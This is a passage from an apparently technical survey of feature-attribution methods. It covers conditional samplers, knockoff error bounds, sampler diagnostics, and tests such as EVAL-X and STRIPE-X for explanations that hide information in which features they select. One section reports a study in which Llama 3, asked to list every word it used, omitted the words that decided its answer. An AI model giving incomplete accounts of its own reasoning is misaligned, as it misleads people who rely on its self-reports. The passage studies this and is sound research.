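These are worst cases. In the pair with $x_1 = 2$, the distance between the correct distribution of $x_2$ and the one with correlation 0.5 is 0.52. To reach an error of 0.52, a model would have to return 1 when $x_2$ is between 1.27 and 2.87 and 0 otherwise. With a logistic model of $x_1 + x_2$, the faulty sampler gives a restricted prediction of 0.936 instead of 0.976, an error of 0.04. An error this small can still be large relative to a small score. The correct score of $x_2$ at (2, 2) is 0.006, but the faulty sampler gives 0.046.

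Another of their bounds shows that conditional sampling protects audits against manipulated models only as far as the sampler is accurate. If two models return the same probabilities for all realistic inputs, and a share $Q$ of the completed inputs is realistic, their restricted predictions can differ by up to $1 - Q$. With an exact sampler, $Q$ is 1 and the two models get the same explanation. With the fitted correlation of 0.5 and $x_1 = 2$, at least 28% of the completions fall where real data almost never occur, so a manipulated model could shift its restricted prediction by 0.28.

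Lin and colleagues compare two logistic regressions on data in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are identical. One puts a weight of 5 on $x_1$ and none on $x_2$, and the other does the reverse. Conditional Shapley values were almost the same for both models, while Shapley values computed with fixed values or marginal sampling could differ greatly between them.

Two similar patients can get rather different conditional explanations even from a perfect sampler, so such differences don't prove that the sampler is bad. For normal features, the distance between the conditional distributions of two nearby inputs is at most $M$ times the distance between the inputs, where $M$ is half the square root of the gap between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $\Sigma^{-1}$. For the pair, this is $\tfrac12\sqrt{10 - 0.53} = 1.54$. If a model's outputs lie between −1 and 1, the bound on how much its explanation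 can change per unit of input change is then $L + 3.1$, compared with $L$ for marginal sampling.

### False discoveries when the feature distribution is estimated

For knockoffs used in feature selection, an error in the feature model can mean too many false discoveries. Candès and colleagues had only preliminary experimental evidence that their method tolerates an estimated feature distribution. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, derived how much of the guarantee survives. Write $P_j$ for the true distribution of feature $j$ given the others and $Q_j$ for the estimate used to make the knockoffs. Over the $n$ rows of a study, they compute

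$$\widehat{KL}_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P_j(x_{ij} \mid x_{i,-j})\; Q_j(\tilde x_{ij} \mid x_{i,-j})}{Q_j(x_{ij} \mid x_{i,-j})\; P_j(\tilde x_{ij} \mid x_{i,-j})},$$

where $x_{i,-j}$ stands for the other features in row $i$. This measures how easily someone who knew both distributions could tell the real column from its knockoff. It is zero if the estimate is exact. For a target rate $q$ and any $\epsilon \ge 0$,

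$$\text{FDR} \le q\,e^{\epsilon} + P\Bigl(\max_{j \text{ null}} \widehat{KL}_j > \epsilon\Bigr).$$

If $q$ is 0.1 and the chance that any null feature exceeds $\epsilon = 0.2$ is 3%, the FDR is at most 0.1 × 1.22 + 0.03 ≈ 0.15.

The sum runs over all rows, so a fixed error in the feature model does more harm in a larger study. Suppose the fitted correlation of the pair is 0.88 instead of 0.9, and the knockoff of $x_2$ is an ordinary conditional draw. Each row adds about 0.017 on average. With 100 rows the total is about 1.7, and the bound allows more than five times the target rate. With 1,000 rows the total is about 17, and the bound is too loose to guarantee anything.

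Unlabelled data can make the estimate precise enough. When the features are jointly normal and each depends directly on only a few others, Barber and colleagues show that the number of unlabelled rows should be much larger than $n\,s\,(\ln p)^2$, where $n$ is the number of labelled rows, $p$ is the number of features and $s$ is the largest number of nonzero entries in a column of $\Sigma^{-1}$. With 500 labelled rows, 1,000 features and $s = 5$, that expression is about 120,000. Some genetics datasets are large enough, but data from a single hospital usually aren't.

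The bound holds for any importance score, even one designed to exploit flaws in the knockoffs. Barber and colleagues expect a lower FDR in practice, because a lasso coefficient reveals little about how a column differs from its knockoff. They also prove that no bound covering all procedures can be much tighter. If $\widehat{KL}_j$ almost always exceeds 0.2, some procedure that would be valid under the estimated distribution has an FDR of at least 0.118, close to the upper bound of 0.122.

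Their proof assumes that the estimated feature model doesn't depend on the study's own rows, but many users fit the model to those rows. *ARK* (2023) examines this practice in simulations, using a shrinkage estimate of the covariance matrix from the same data.

### Held-out likelihood and imputation error

The first diagnostic is to hide known values in held-out rows and see how well the sampler predicts them. This should be done separately for each number of visible features, and with the feature sets the explanation will use. The table gives the expected results for three samplers of $x_2$ given $x_1$ in the correlated pair. Errors are squared, and the log-likelihood is per row.

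| Sampler | Error of average draw | Error of single draw | Log-likelihood | Best classifier accuracy | Score of $x_2$ at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.19 | 0.38 | −0.59 | 50% | +0.2 |
| Correlation 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.10 | −1.01 | 69% | −1.8 |
| Correct mean, half the spread | 0.19 | 0.24 | −1.40 | 66% | +0.2 |

The error of the average draw doesn't distinguish the third sampler from the correct one. The error of a single draw is even lower for the third sampler, because values close to the mean make good guesses. Someone who chose between samplers by this error would pick the one with too little variety. The log-likelihood detects both faults, but it is hard to compute for many generators, including diffusion models. For those, one can use the rank check described above alongside the imputation error.

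The likelihood ranks the third sampler last, although that sampler gives $x_2$ the correct score and the second sampler gives it a badly wrong one. Likelihood depends on every aspect of the features, including those that don't affect the explained model's output. Frye and colleagues' error, which compares the full prediction with the estimated restricted prediction, is therefore a useful addition. Neither measure has a known best value on real data, so a single result can't show that a sampler is good enough. Both measures average over rows, so they can hide errors in a rare group.

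### A classifier that separates real from completed inputs

The next test is to train a classifier to tell real rows from completed rows, mixed in equal numbers. The best possible accuracy is 50% plus half the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the distance that appears in the bound on the scores. An accuracy of 69% on new rows therefore implies a distance of at least about 0.37. The completed rows should come from data that the sampler didn't train on, and each row should be in the same split as its completed version when the data is divided into training and test sets for the classifier.

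High accuracy shows that the sampler is wrong, but an accuracy of 50% may only mean that the classifier is weak. The test can also miss failures in a rare group. If the sampler fails completely for 1% of the rows and is perfect for the rest, the best possible accuracy is 50.5%. With images, the opposite problem is more likely. A classifier may detect generated pixels by a faint texture that doesn't affect the explained model, and so reach nearly 100% accuracy even though the importance scores are fine. Inspecting the rows that the classifier identifies most confidently helps to tell a harmless artefact from an impossible combination of features.

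### The swap test and knockoffs that fail it

Knockoffs need a stricter test that checks the swap property itself. *Deep Knockoffs* recommends testing it twice, once by swapping all features and once by swapping a random half. Suppose Gaussian knockoffs of the pair are made with the fitted correlation of 0.5 and the largest allowed $s$, which is 1. The two knockoffs have a correlation of 0.88 with each other, close to the correct 0.9, so swapping both features reveals little except that each knockoff has a variance of 0.82 instead of 1. Swapping $x_2$ alone makes the failure obvious, because $x_1$ and the knockoff of $x_2$ have a correlation of only 0.40 instead of 0.9.

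*Deep Knockoffs* offers three ways to measure the difference between the original and swapped data. The simplest compares covariance matrices, but it misses any dependence that isn't a correlation. If $x_2$ is $x_1$ with a random sign, the two are uncorrelated, so normal knockoffs are generated as if they were independent and pass the covariance test. But the two features have the same absolute value in every real row and in almost no row where a feature has been replaced. A nearest-neighbour test would detect this. It pools the original and swapped data, finds the closest row to each row, and counts how often both come from the same set. The expected share is one half for exact knockoffs and higher for faulty ones. The third measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares how similar rows are within and between the two sets, and can also detect differences that covariances miss.

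The deep generator in that paper trains on this third measure. Its loss also penalises knockoffs that are too similar to the originals, because exact copies would pass all three tests.

Blain, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2024), in *When Knockoffs fail*, use a classifier for the comparison and find that common generators fail, especially when features depend strongly on each other. Gaussian knockoffs can fail because the data aren't Gaussian or because the covariance estimate is poor, which is likely with many features and few rows. The irrelevant features' scores are then no longer equally likely to be positive or negative, so the selection rule underestimates its false discoveries. Blain and colleagues report a "massive inflation of false positives". Neural generators don't assume Gaussian data, but they need many rows, and there is no proof that the knockoffs they produce are exchangeable.

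The repair uses the sequential construction, with one regression per feature, typically a lasso. It adds shuffled prediction errors to the predictions to get the knockoff. In the paper's tests, this restored error control on simulated data and on real brain scans with simulated outcomes. The supporting proof assumes that the features are normally distributed and that the regressions become exact as the data grow. Shuffling also assumes that the errors have the same spread across all observations, which is false for a laboratory value that varies more among sick patients than healthy ones.

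A faster version predicts each feature from the other original features alone, so the regressions can run in parallel. For two normal features with correlation $\rho$, the two knockoffs have a correlation of $\rho^3$ instead of $\rho$. That is 0.97 instead of 0.99 for near-duplicates, 0.73 instead of 0.9 for the usual pair, and 0.19 instead of 0.58 in the worst case. This fits Blain and colleagues' advice that the faster version is reasonable when dependence is strong. They found its results very close to those of the sequential version in high-dimensional problems.

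### Other samplers and cases with known answers

Rerunning the explanation with a different kind of sampler, such as a forest instead of a copula, while keeping the model, inputs and summary the same, shows which scores depend on the sampler. Some of the difference may be noise, so one should first repeat the explanation with the same sampler and new random draws. If a score changes sign between samplers, at least one sampler is wrong, and the score shouldn't support a conclusion until someone finds out which. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two samplers trained on the same table can both miss the same rare group.

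The last diagnostic uses data for which the correct answer is known. One option is to generate features from a known distribution, fit the sampler to them, and compare its restricted predictions for the real model with the exact ones. This tests the whole procedure, but artificial features are usually simpler than real ones. If the test data come from a normal distribution, a normal sampler will do well even if it fits the real data badly.

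Another option is to keep the real features and generate labels from a known formula, as Blain and colleagues did with brain scans. Researchers can then count false discoveries under realistic dependence between features. The exact restricted predictions are still unknown, so this design can test which features a method selects but not the size of their scores.

### Whether the generator is worth its cost

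Training and testing a generator takes considerable work, and recent evidence from a related method suggests that this work can be wasted. Integrated Gradients explains an image classifier's output by moving in small steps along a straight path from a reference image, usually black, to the image being explained. For each pixel, it multiplies the classifier's gradient by the change in that pixel at each step and adds up the results. Several newer versions use a curved path from a diffusion or flow model instead, to make the intermediate images look more natural.

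In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) separated the effect of the path from that of the starting image, using three image collections, two classifiers and nine quality measures. Their simplest alternative follows a straight line from random Gaussian noise limited to valid pixel values, and needs no generator. The table gives averages for two of the measures, the deletion and insertion tests.

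| Starting image and path | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Black, straight | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| Diffusion model | 0.156 | 0.320 |
| Flow model (PixelDiT) | 0.136 | 0.335 |
| One noise image, straight | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| Average over 16 noise images, straight | 0.090 | 0.458 |

A single noise image did significantly better than the diffusion path in 40 of 48 comparisons across datasets, classifiers and measures, and worse in none. Against the flow model, it did better in 23 and worse in 5. Averaging over 16 images takes 16 times as many gradient steps, so the single noise image is the fairer comparison. The generators also start from a noise image matched to each photograph. When the researchers swapped these noise images between photographs and used straight paths, the deletion results improved in all 12 settings. Much of the generators' apparent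 advantage evidently came from not starting with a black image.

This finding concerns paths, which conditional removal doesn't use. In Integrated Gradients, the scores always add up to the difference between the predictions for the final and starting images. With fixed endpoints, changing the path can only redistribute that total among the features, and it has no effect on the scores if the model is a sum of separate contributions from each feature. In removal, the replacement distribution determines the quantity being measured. For $f = x_1 + x_2$ at (2, 2), Integrated Gradients gives $x_2$ an average score of 2 over starting points with mean zero, whatever the path, while conditional removal of $x_2$ gives 0.2. Replacing $x_2$ with independent noise would also give 2, the marginal score. Independent noise therefore can't substitute for a conditional sampler when the explanation is supposed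 to account for the dependence between features.

The quality measures also limit the comparison. Kavak and Wachinger fill deleted pixels with the mean colour and describe this as common practice that avoids off-distribution artefacts. But mean filling can create off-distribution inputs, as shown earlier, so the deletion results partly reflect how the classifier responds to grey patches. The results do not measure how close a method comes to the restricted prediction. Kavak and Wachinger also did not test paths through the compressed space of a variational autoencoder.

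Their way of testing does apply to removal. A new sampler should be compared with the reasonable alternative that needs the least computation, with everything else unchanged. The errors Olsen and colleagues measured, given earlier, allow this comparison for tables. A Gaussian copula achieved 99% of VAEAC's improvement over marginal sampling on the numeric abalone data and 73% on the wine data, and it was slightly better than VAEAC on the diabetes data. For numeric tables like these, modelling the dependence between features mattered far more than using a neural network to do it. The copula had no result for the two datasets with categorical features, where VAEAC's extra computation is easier to justify.

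## Checking whether the explanation hides information in its choice of features

An explanation can mislead even when the conditional sampler passes all of these tests. The removal method assigns a value to a given set of features, but a separate procedure chooses the set, usually with access to the whole input. Puli and colleagues describe a method that explains whether a patient has pneumonia or a cold. If the full record points to pneumonia, the method shows the patient's height, and otherwise it shows their hair colour. Neither value is relevant to the diagnosis, but anyone who has seen a few of these explanations can infer the diagnosis from which feature appears.

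### The definition and its three forms

Write $e(x)$ for the set of features a method selects for input $x$, $v$ for one particular set, and $x_v$ for the values of its features. Let $E_v$ be 1 if the method selects exactly $v$ and 0 otherwise. Someone who reads the explanation learns the values $x_v$ and also learns that $E_v = 1$. Puli and colleagues define an explanation as encoding if, for some explanations that occur with positive probability, the label still depends on $E_v$ once the values are known:

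$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v.$$

Encoding requires that the visible values don't determine which set of features the method selects. Given those values, the probability of the label must also depend on whether the method selects the set $v$. A method that shows one of two features at random doesn't encode, because its choice is unrelated to the label. A method that always shows the same features doesn't encode either, because its selection never varies.

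The explanation in the pneumonia example encodes by position, as does L2X when it identifies a digit by the location of one pixel. An explanation can also encode by prediction. For the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great," a method can correctly predict from the whole text that the review is negative. It can then show "terrible", which describes the day rather than the movie, because that word on its own suggests a negative review more strongly than "not great" does.

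An explanation that encodes by control flow leaves out a control-flow feature, as those from L2X and INVASE often did in the synthetic tests. Attention maps can also leave one out. Puli and colleagues construct an attention network that predicts as well as any model could but never puts its largest attention weights on the control-flow feature.

The smallest example is a noisy version of the coins used earlier. The features $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fair coin flips. If $c = 1$, the label $y$ copies $a$ with probability 0.9, and if $c = 0$, it copies $b$ with probability 0.9. The encoding method shows $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$. Given only that $a = 1$, the probability of label 1 is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.7. But the method shows $a$ only when $c = 1$, so when it shows $a = 1$, the probability of label 1 is 0.9.

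### Rescoring the original model and retraining a new one

The check that needs the least computation is to mask the features an explanation ranks highest and run the original model again. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much of the drop in accuracy can come from the masking itself. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a network trained on complete photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on the masked photographs reached 63.5%, so most of the useful information was still there.

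Scores that rely on rescoring are also easy to inflate. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) inflated "comprehensiveness", which measures how much confidence a text classifier loses without the selected words. They added a detector that lowers the confidence when those words are missing. Accuracy on complete movie reviews didn't change, but comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for explanations based on attention and from 0.01 to 0.65 for words highlighted at random.

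Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) to separate the effect of losing information from the other effects of masking. ROAR masks the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trains new networks, and measures how far accuracy falls. A larger fall means a better ranking. In their tests, simple gradients, Integrated Gradients and a third basic method did no better than random rankings.

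"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" also tests ROAR (remove and retrain) on artificial data with 16 features, of which four were informative. The features were ranked in the worst possible order, with the twelve uninformative ones first, and removed in that order. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until all twelve uninformative features had been removed.

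However, ROAR doesn't detect the encoding in the three-bit example. When $c = 1$, the explanation method selects $a$, and removing $a$ leaves $b$ and $c$, which then contain no information about the label. The same happens with $b$ when $c = 0$. The new model can only guess, so the explanation gets the best possible score, as does one that also shows $c$. If the new model is instead trained on the selected features, it can learn the selector's code, as described earlier.

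Recent work still relies on tests of this kind. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that the shape of the removed area can leak information, so it also uses ROAD, a variant that fills removed pixels from their surroundings. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that both ROAR and ROAD are biased towards blurry importance maps. Filling in the removed area also wouldn't help in the three-bit example, where ROAR's mistake doesn't depend on that area's shape.

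### What EVAL-X can and cannot detect

EVAL-X, which trains its predictor on random masks, scores an explanation by the average log-likelihood of the label given only the selected values:

$$\text{EVAL-X}(e) = E\bigl[\log P(y \mid x_{e(x)})\bigr].$$

Random masks keep the predictor from learning a selector's code. Puli and colleagues define two standards for how well a test protects against encoding, and ROAR meets neither. A test has *weak detection* if no encoding explanation can get the best possible score, and *strong detection* if every non-encoding explanation scores higher than every encoding one.

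EVAL-X has weak detection, meaning that an explanation can't get the best possible score if its choice of features carries information about the label beyond the selected values. An explanation falls short of that score by the average KL divergence between the label's probabilities given the full input and given the selected values. This divergence is zero only if the selected values predict the label as well as the full input does, in which case the choice of features adds no information.

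But many explanations can't reach the best score because they must be short. If an explanation in the three-bit example may contain only one feature, the encoding method scores best. When it shows $a$, the predictor assigns a probability of 0.7 to the label being equal to $a$, but the two are equal 90% of the time. The same holds for $b$, so the score is 0.9 ln 0.7 + 0.1 ln 0.3 = −0.44. If a method always shows $a$, the predictor assigns the same probability, but the label equals $a$ only 70% of the time, so the score is 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 = −0.61. Always showing $c$ scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, the same as guessing.

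EVAL-X therefore ranks an encoding explanation above two that don't encode, so it is not a strong detector. The selector can use the hidden value of $c$ to show a value that probably matches the label, which raises the score even though the code itself does not.

As with the noiseless coins, accuracy doesn't reveal the missing feature. In Puli and colleagues' simulations, several encoding explanations matched the best possible accuracy and AUROC. EVAL-X users should therefore look at the log-likelihood.

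Weak detection also assumes an accurate predictor. Suppose the label depends on two coin flips, and two other features are noise. If the predictor mistakenly returns label 1 whenever only the first noise feature is visible and label 0 whenever only the second is, a selector can get a perfect score by showing whichever noise feature produces the correct label. Such errors are a particular concern for small selections from large images, because random masks almost never produce these selections in training.

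### Subtracting a penalty for encoding

STRIPE-X, which Puli and colleagues developed to get strong detection, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

$$\text{STRIPE-X}(e) = \text{EVAL-X}(e) - \alpha\, E\bigl[I(E_v;\, y \mid x_v)\bigr].$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much learning whether the method selected $v$ reduces uncertainty about the label, given the visible values. Its average is zero exactly when the explanation doesn't encode. In the three-bit example with $a$ visible, the uncertainty about the label is 0.611. Learning whether the method selected $a$ reveals $c$ and reduces the uncertainty to ½ × 0.325 + ½ × 0.693 = 0.509, so the encoding term is 0.611 − 0.509 ≈ 0.10. With $\alpha = 20$, the weight used in the paper, the score falls to about −2.5.

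| Selected features | EVAL-X | Encoding term | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ if $c = 1$, otherwise $b$ | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.5 |
| Always $a$ | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always $c$ | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| $c$, with $a$ if $c = 1$ or $b$ if $c = 0$ | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| All three | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

A non-encoding explanation can't score worse than guessing from the label's overall frequencies. If the label is 0 and 1 equally often, guessing scores −0.69, so a STRIPE-X score below this is a sign of encoding.

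To estimate the encoding term, one trains a classifier to predict from the visible values whether the method selected this set, once with the label as an extra input and once without it. The more the label changes the classifier's prediction, the larger the term.

Puli and colleagues tested this on images made of two colour patches and two photographs, each of a cat or a dog. The colour of the upper patch determined which photograph the label came from. They expressed the ROAR scores so that higher is better, as for the other two tests.

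| Selected patches | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and relevant photograph | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower photograph | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Encodes by position | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| Encodes by prediction | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Encodes by control flow | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

Only STRIPE-X ranks all three encoding methods below both of the other methods. But the result for control flow is closer than it should be. The difference between −0.41 and −0.87 implies an encoding term of 0.023, whereas a perfect classifier of cats and dogs would give one of 0.22.

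The weight $\alpha$ is a more serious problem because no single value works for all pairs of explanations. The proof of strong detection shows only that a large enough value exists for any given pair. Suppose the three-bit method also shows one of 50 irrelevant features, chosen according to something equally irrelevant. The explanation still hides $c$ in the same way and has an EVAL-X score of −0.44. But given the visible values, the method now selects any particular set only 1% of the time, so the encoding term falls to 0.0012. With $\alpha = 20$, the STRIPE-X score is −0.46, which fails to reveal the encoding. Detecting it would require $\alpha$ to be above 200.

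Puli and colleagues' tests involved only a few possible selections, but a selector that picks 50 pixels will rarely pick the same set twice. A larger weight on the encoding term also magnifies errors in estimating it. Even at $\alpha = 20$, an error of 0.02 moves the correct three-bit explanation's score from −0.33 to −0.73, below the threshold.

The definition suggests a simpler check that doesn't depend on how often a set occurs. If an explanation doesn't encode, the probability EVAL-X gives a label should match how often that label occurs among inputs with the same explanation. In the three-bit example, with or without the irrelevant features, EVAL-X gives a label a probability of 0.7, but the label is correct 90% of the time. A mismatch could also come from an error in EVAL-X, which one can rule out by confirming that its probabilities are accurate on random masks of similar size. A match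 doesn't rule out encoding, because errors in opposite directions can cancel across a group of many explanations.

### Why REAL-X encoded after finding every control-flow feature

In the original synthetic tests, REAL-X could select as many features as it needed, and it selected the control-flow feature in every case. When Puli and colleagues allowed it only one feature on simulated data like the three bits, it matched the control-flow construction on at least 80% of inputs. On the cat and dog images, where it could select one patch, it matched the construction on every image in the dataset.

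These results are consistent because REAL-X found the best selection under its objective in both cases. For the three-bit data, Puli and colleagues prove that the encoding method is the best one-feature explanation under EVAL-X, and REAL-X optimises the same quantity. They also searched the simulated data directly for the best selection instead of training a selector, so poor training isn't the cause. Most of the mismatches probably come from ties, since showing $a$ or $b$ gives the same score when the two are equal.

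This also happens without a strict limit if the penalty is large enough, as with the noiseless coins. Here REAL-X leaves out $c$ but still shows $a$ or $b$ when the penalty per feature is between 0.12 and 0.25. Jethani and colleagues used penalties of 0.05 and 0.1 in the original synthetic tests.

Their rule for images is to choose the fewest features that keep accuracy within 5% of the full model's. In the three-bit example, this rule would pick the encoding explanation, because leaving out $c$ doesn't reduce accuracy at all. A rule based on log-likelihood would detect the lost information. Oosterhuis and colleagues' finding that REAL-X can produce encoding explanations also fits this account.

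Ellinson and colleagues prove that joint training with a fixed mask value can hide a control-flow feature, without losing accuracy, for at least the share of inputs in the feature's most common branch. If 90% of patients are on the ward that makes one set of laboratory results relevant, the explanations can omit the ward for 90% of patients.

They also argue that drawing replacements from the conditional distribution makes such a code impossible, because the predictor can't tell which values are real. But a reader of the explanation still knows which features the method selected. In the three-bit example with one feature allowed, such a predictor would give the correct label a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 when $a$ and $b$ agree in its input and 0.5 when they differ. Selecting $a$ or $b$ according to $c$ would score −0.51, which is better than the −0.61 for always selecting $a$.

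### High EVAL-X scores from a list of typical words

Hsia and colleagues obtained high EVAL-X scores on movie reviews with a method that uses only the classifier's predicted label. It selects the words in each review that are most typical of that label in the training data. They counted encoding as detected if accuracy under EVAL-X was more than 10% below the classifier's own 92.5%. Selecting ten words gave an accuracy of 83.7%, which was enough to avoid detection, and selecting 100 gave 92.4%.

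They also trained four approximations of EVAL-X and picked words for which most of these returned the desired label. With one word per review, accuracy under the real EVAL-X was 84%, compared with 89% for the classifier. So anyone who can train a similar evaluator can search for selections that score well under EVAL-X.

The selected words are real evidence about the sentiment, so these explanations are less misleading than one that selects a meaningless pixel. But if a review calls the acting superb and the plot dull, the method shows only the side that agrees with the prediction, and the reader can't tell that the review was mixed. Hsia and colleagues relied on accuracy and AUROC, which are poor at detecting encoding. Their results are a good reason not to rank methods by those two measures, but they don't show how the selections would have scored on log-likelihood.

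### When the explanation method uses the label

Explanations can also reveal the label if the method has access to it. SHAP, LIME and many other methods compute separate scores for each class, and users often request the scores for the true class. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) call this label leakage in *Don't be fooled*. It differs from encoding because the extra information comes from the recorded outcome rather than from hidden features.

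Suppose one symptom raises a patient's risk of death to 80%, another lowers it to 20%, and together they leave it at 50%. Scores for the true class rank the first symptom highest for patients who died and the second highest for those who survived. The top symptom alone then gives the true outcome a probability of 80%, although the full record gives it only 50%.

Using the predicted class prevents leakage of the true label on average, because the explanation then depends only on the input. But the explanation can still overstate the case for the predicted class. A doctor who reads only the highlighted passages about a patient with a 52% risk of death might miss all the evidence against the prediction.

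Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath propose scoring features by how close they bring the prediction for all classes to the full prediction. Their method SHAP-KL computes Shapley values with

$$v(S) = -\text{KL}\bigl(P(y \mid x)\,\|\,P(y \mid x_S)\bigr).$$

Researchers tested ten methods on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge summaries. When the methods used the true class to choose features, the top features from several common methods gave the label a higher likelihood than the full input did. The top features from SHAP-KL and its faster version mostly gave it a likelihood equal to or lower than the full input did. Errors in the masked predictor can cause a small excess, but the excess for those common methods was larger.

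With the predicted class, the advantage was less consistent. The table gives the log-likelihood for the best method of each kind, averaged over all selection sizes.

| Data | Methods that consider all classes | Methods that explain the predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| Heart recordings | REAL-X, −0.068 | Grad-CAM, −0.069 |
| Retinal photographs | FastSHAP-KL, −1.400 | Integrated Gradients, −1.443 |
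| Discharge summaries | SHAP-KL, −0.618 | LIME and SHAP-S, −0.614 |

Considering all classes doesn't prevent encoding, since REAL-X considers them all and still hid the control-flow feature. Scores for a single class are also useful when the class is the same for every input, such as when chemists want to know which parts of molecules help stop bacterial growth.

### Explanations written by a language model

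Puli and colleagues also tested explanations from Llama 3, a 2024 language model. They generated 10,000 short reviews that each described a day with one adjective and a movie with another. Some reviews ended with "that is it" and others with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. The model had to name the sentiment about the movie and list the words it had used to decide.

For more than 70% of the reviews, Llama 3 listed the adjective that applied to the movie but not the ending that determined which adjective applied. On the five most common selections, the EVAL-X score was −0.497 and the encoding term was 0.114, giving a STRIPE-X score of −2.78.

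The prompt told the model to include every word it had looked at, but also to select as few words as possible. The model may have followed the second instruction at the expense of the first. The test therefore shows that asking for a complete list doesn't guarantee one, but it provides little evidence of how often newer models leave out words they looked at.

### What to report alongside an explanation

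A reader can judge a selection only with some information about how it was made. The report should include:

- whether the explanation concerns the recorded label or a model's output, which class it explains, and whether the method had access to the true label;
- how removal worked, and how accurate the sampler or masked predictor was on sets as small as the ones in the explanation;
- the limit or penalty on the number of features, how the analyst chose it, and how the selections change with a slightly looser one;
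- the EVAL-X log-likelihood on new data, compared with the full input, no features, and the best fixed selection of the same size;
- the encoding term as a separate number, with the share of inputs it covers;
- how often EVAL-X is right at each level of probability it returns.

For the one-feature explanation of the three bits, the log-likelihood is −0.44, compared with −0.33 for the full input, −0.61 for the best fixed choice and −0.69 for no features. The encoding term is 0.10, and EVAL-X is right 90% of the time when it gives a probability of 70%. These figures show that the selection is useful but hides information. They are more informative than the single STRIPE-X score of −2.5, which ranks this explanation far below one that always shows $c$ and predicts nothing.

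If the figures suggest encoding, the analyst can look for the hidden feature by training a small decision tree to predict the selection from all the features. Here the tree would split on $c$. Adding $c$ to every explanation removes the encoding and raises the log-likelihood to −0.33, but gives the reader one more feature to read.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that authors rarely state the assumptions needed to interpret the scores causally. An analyst who intends a causal interpretation should state those assumptions next to the scores.
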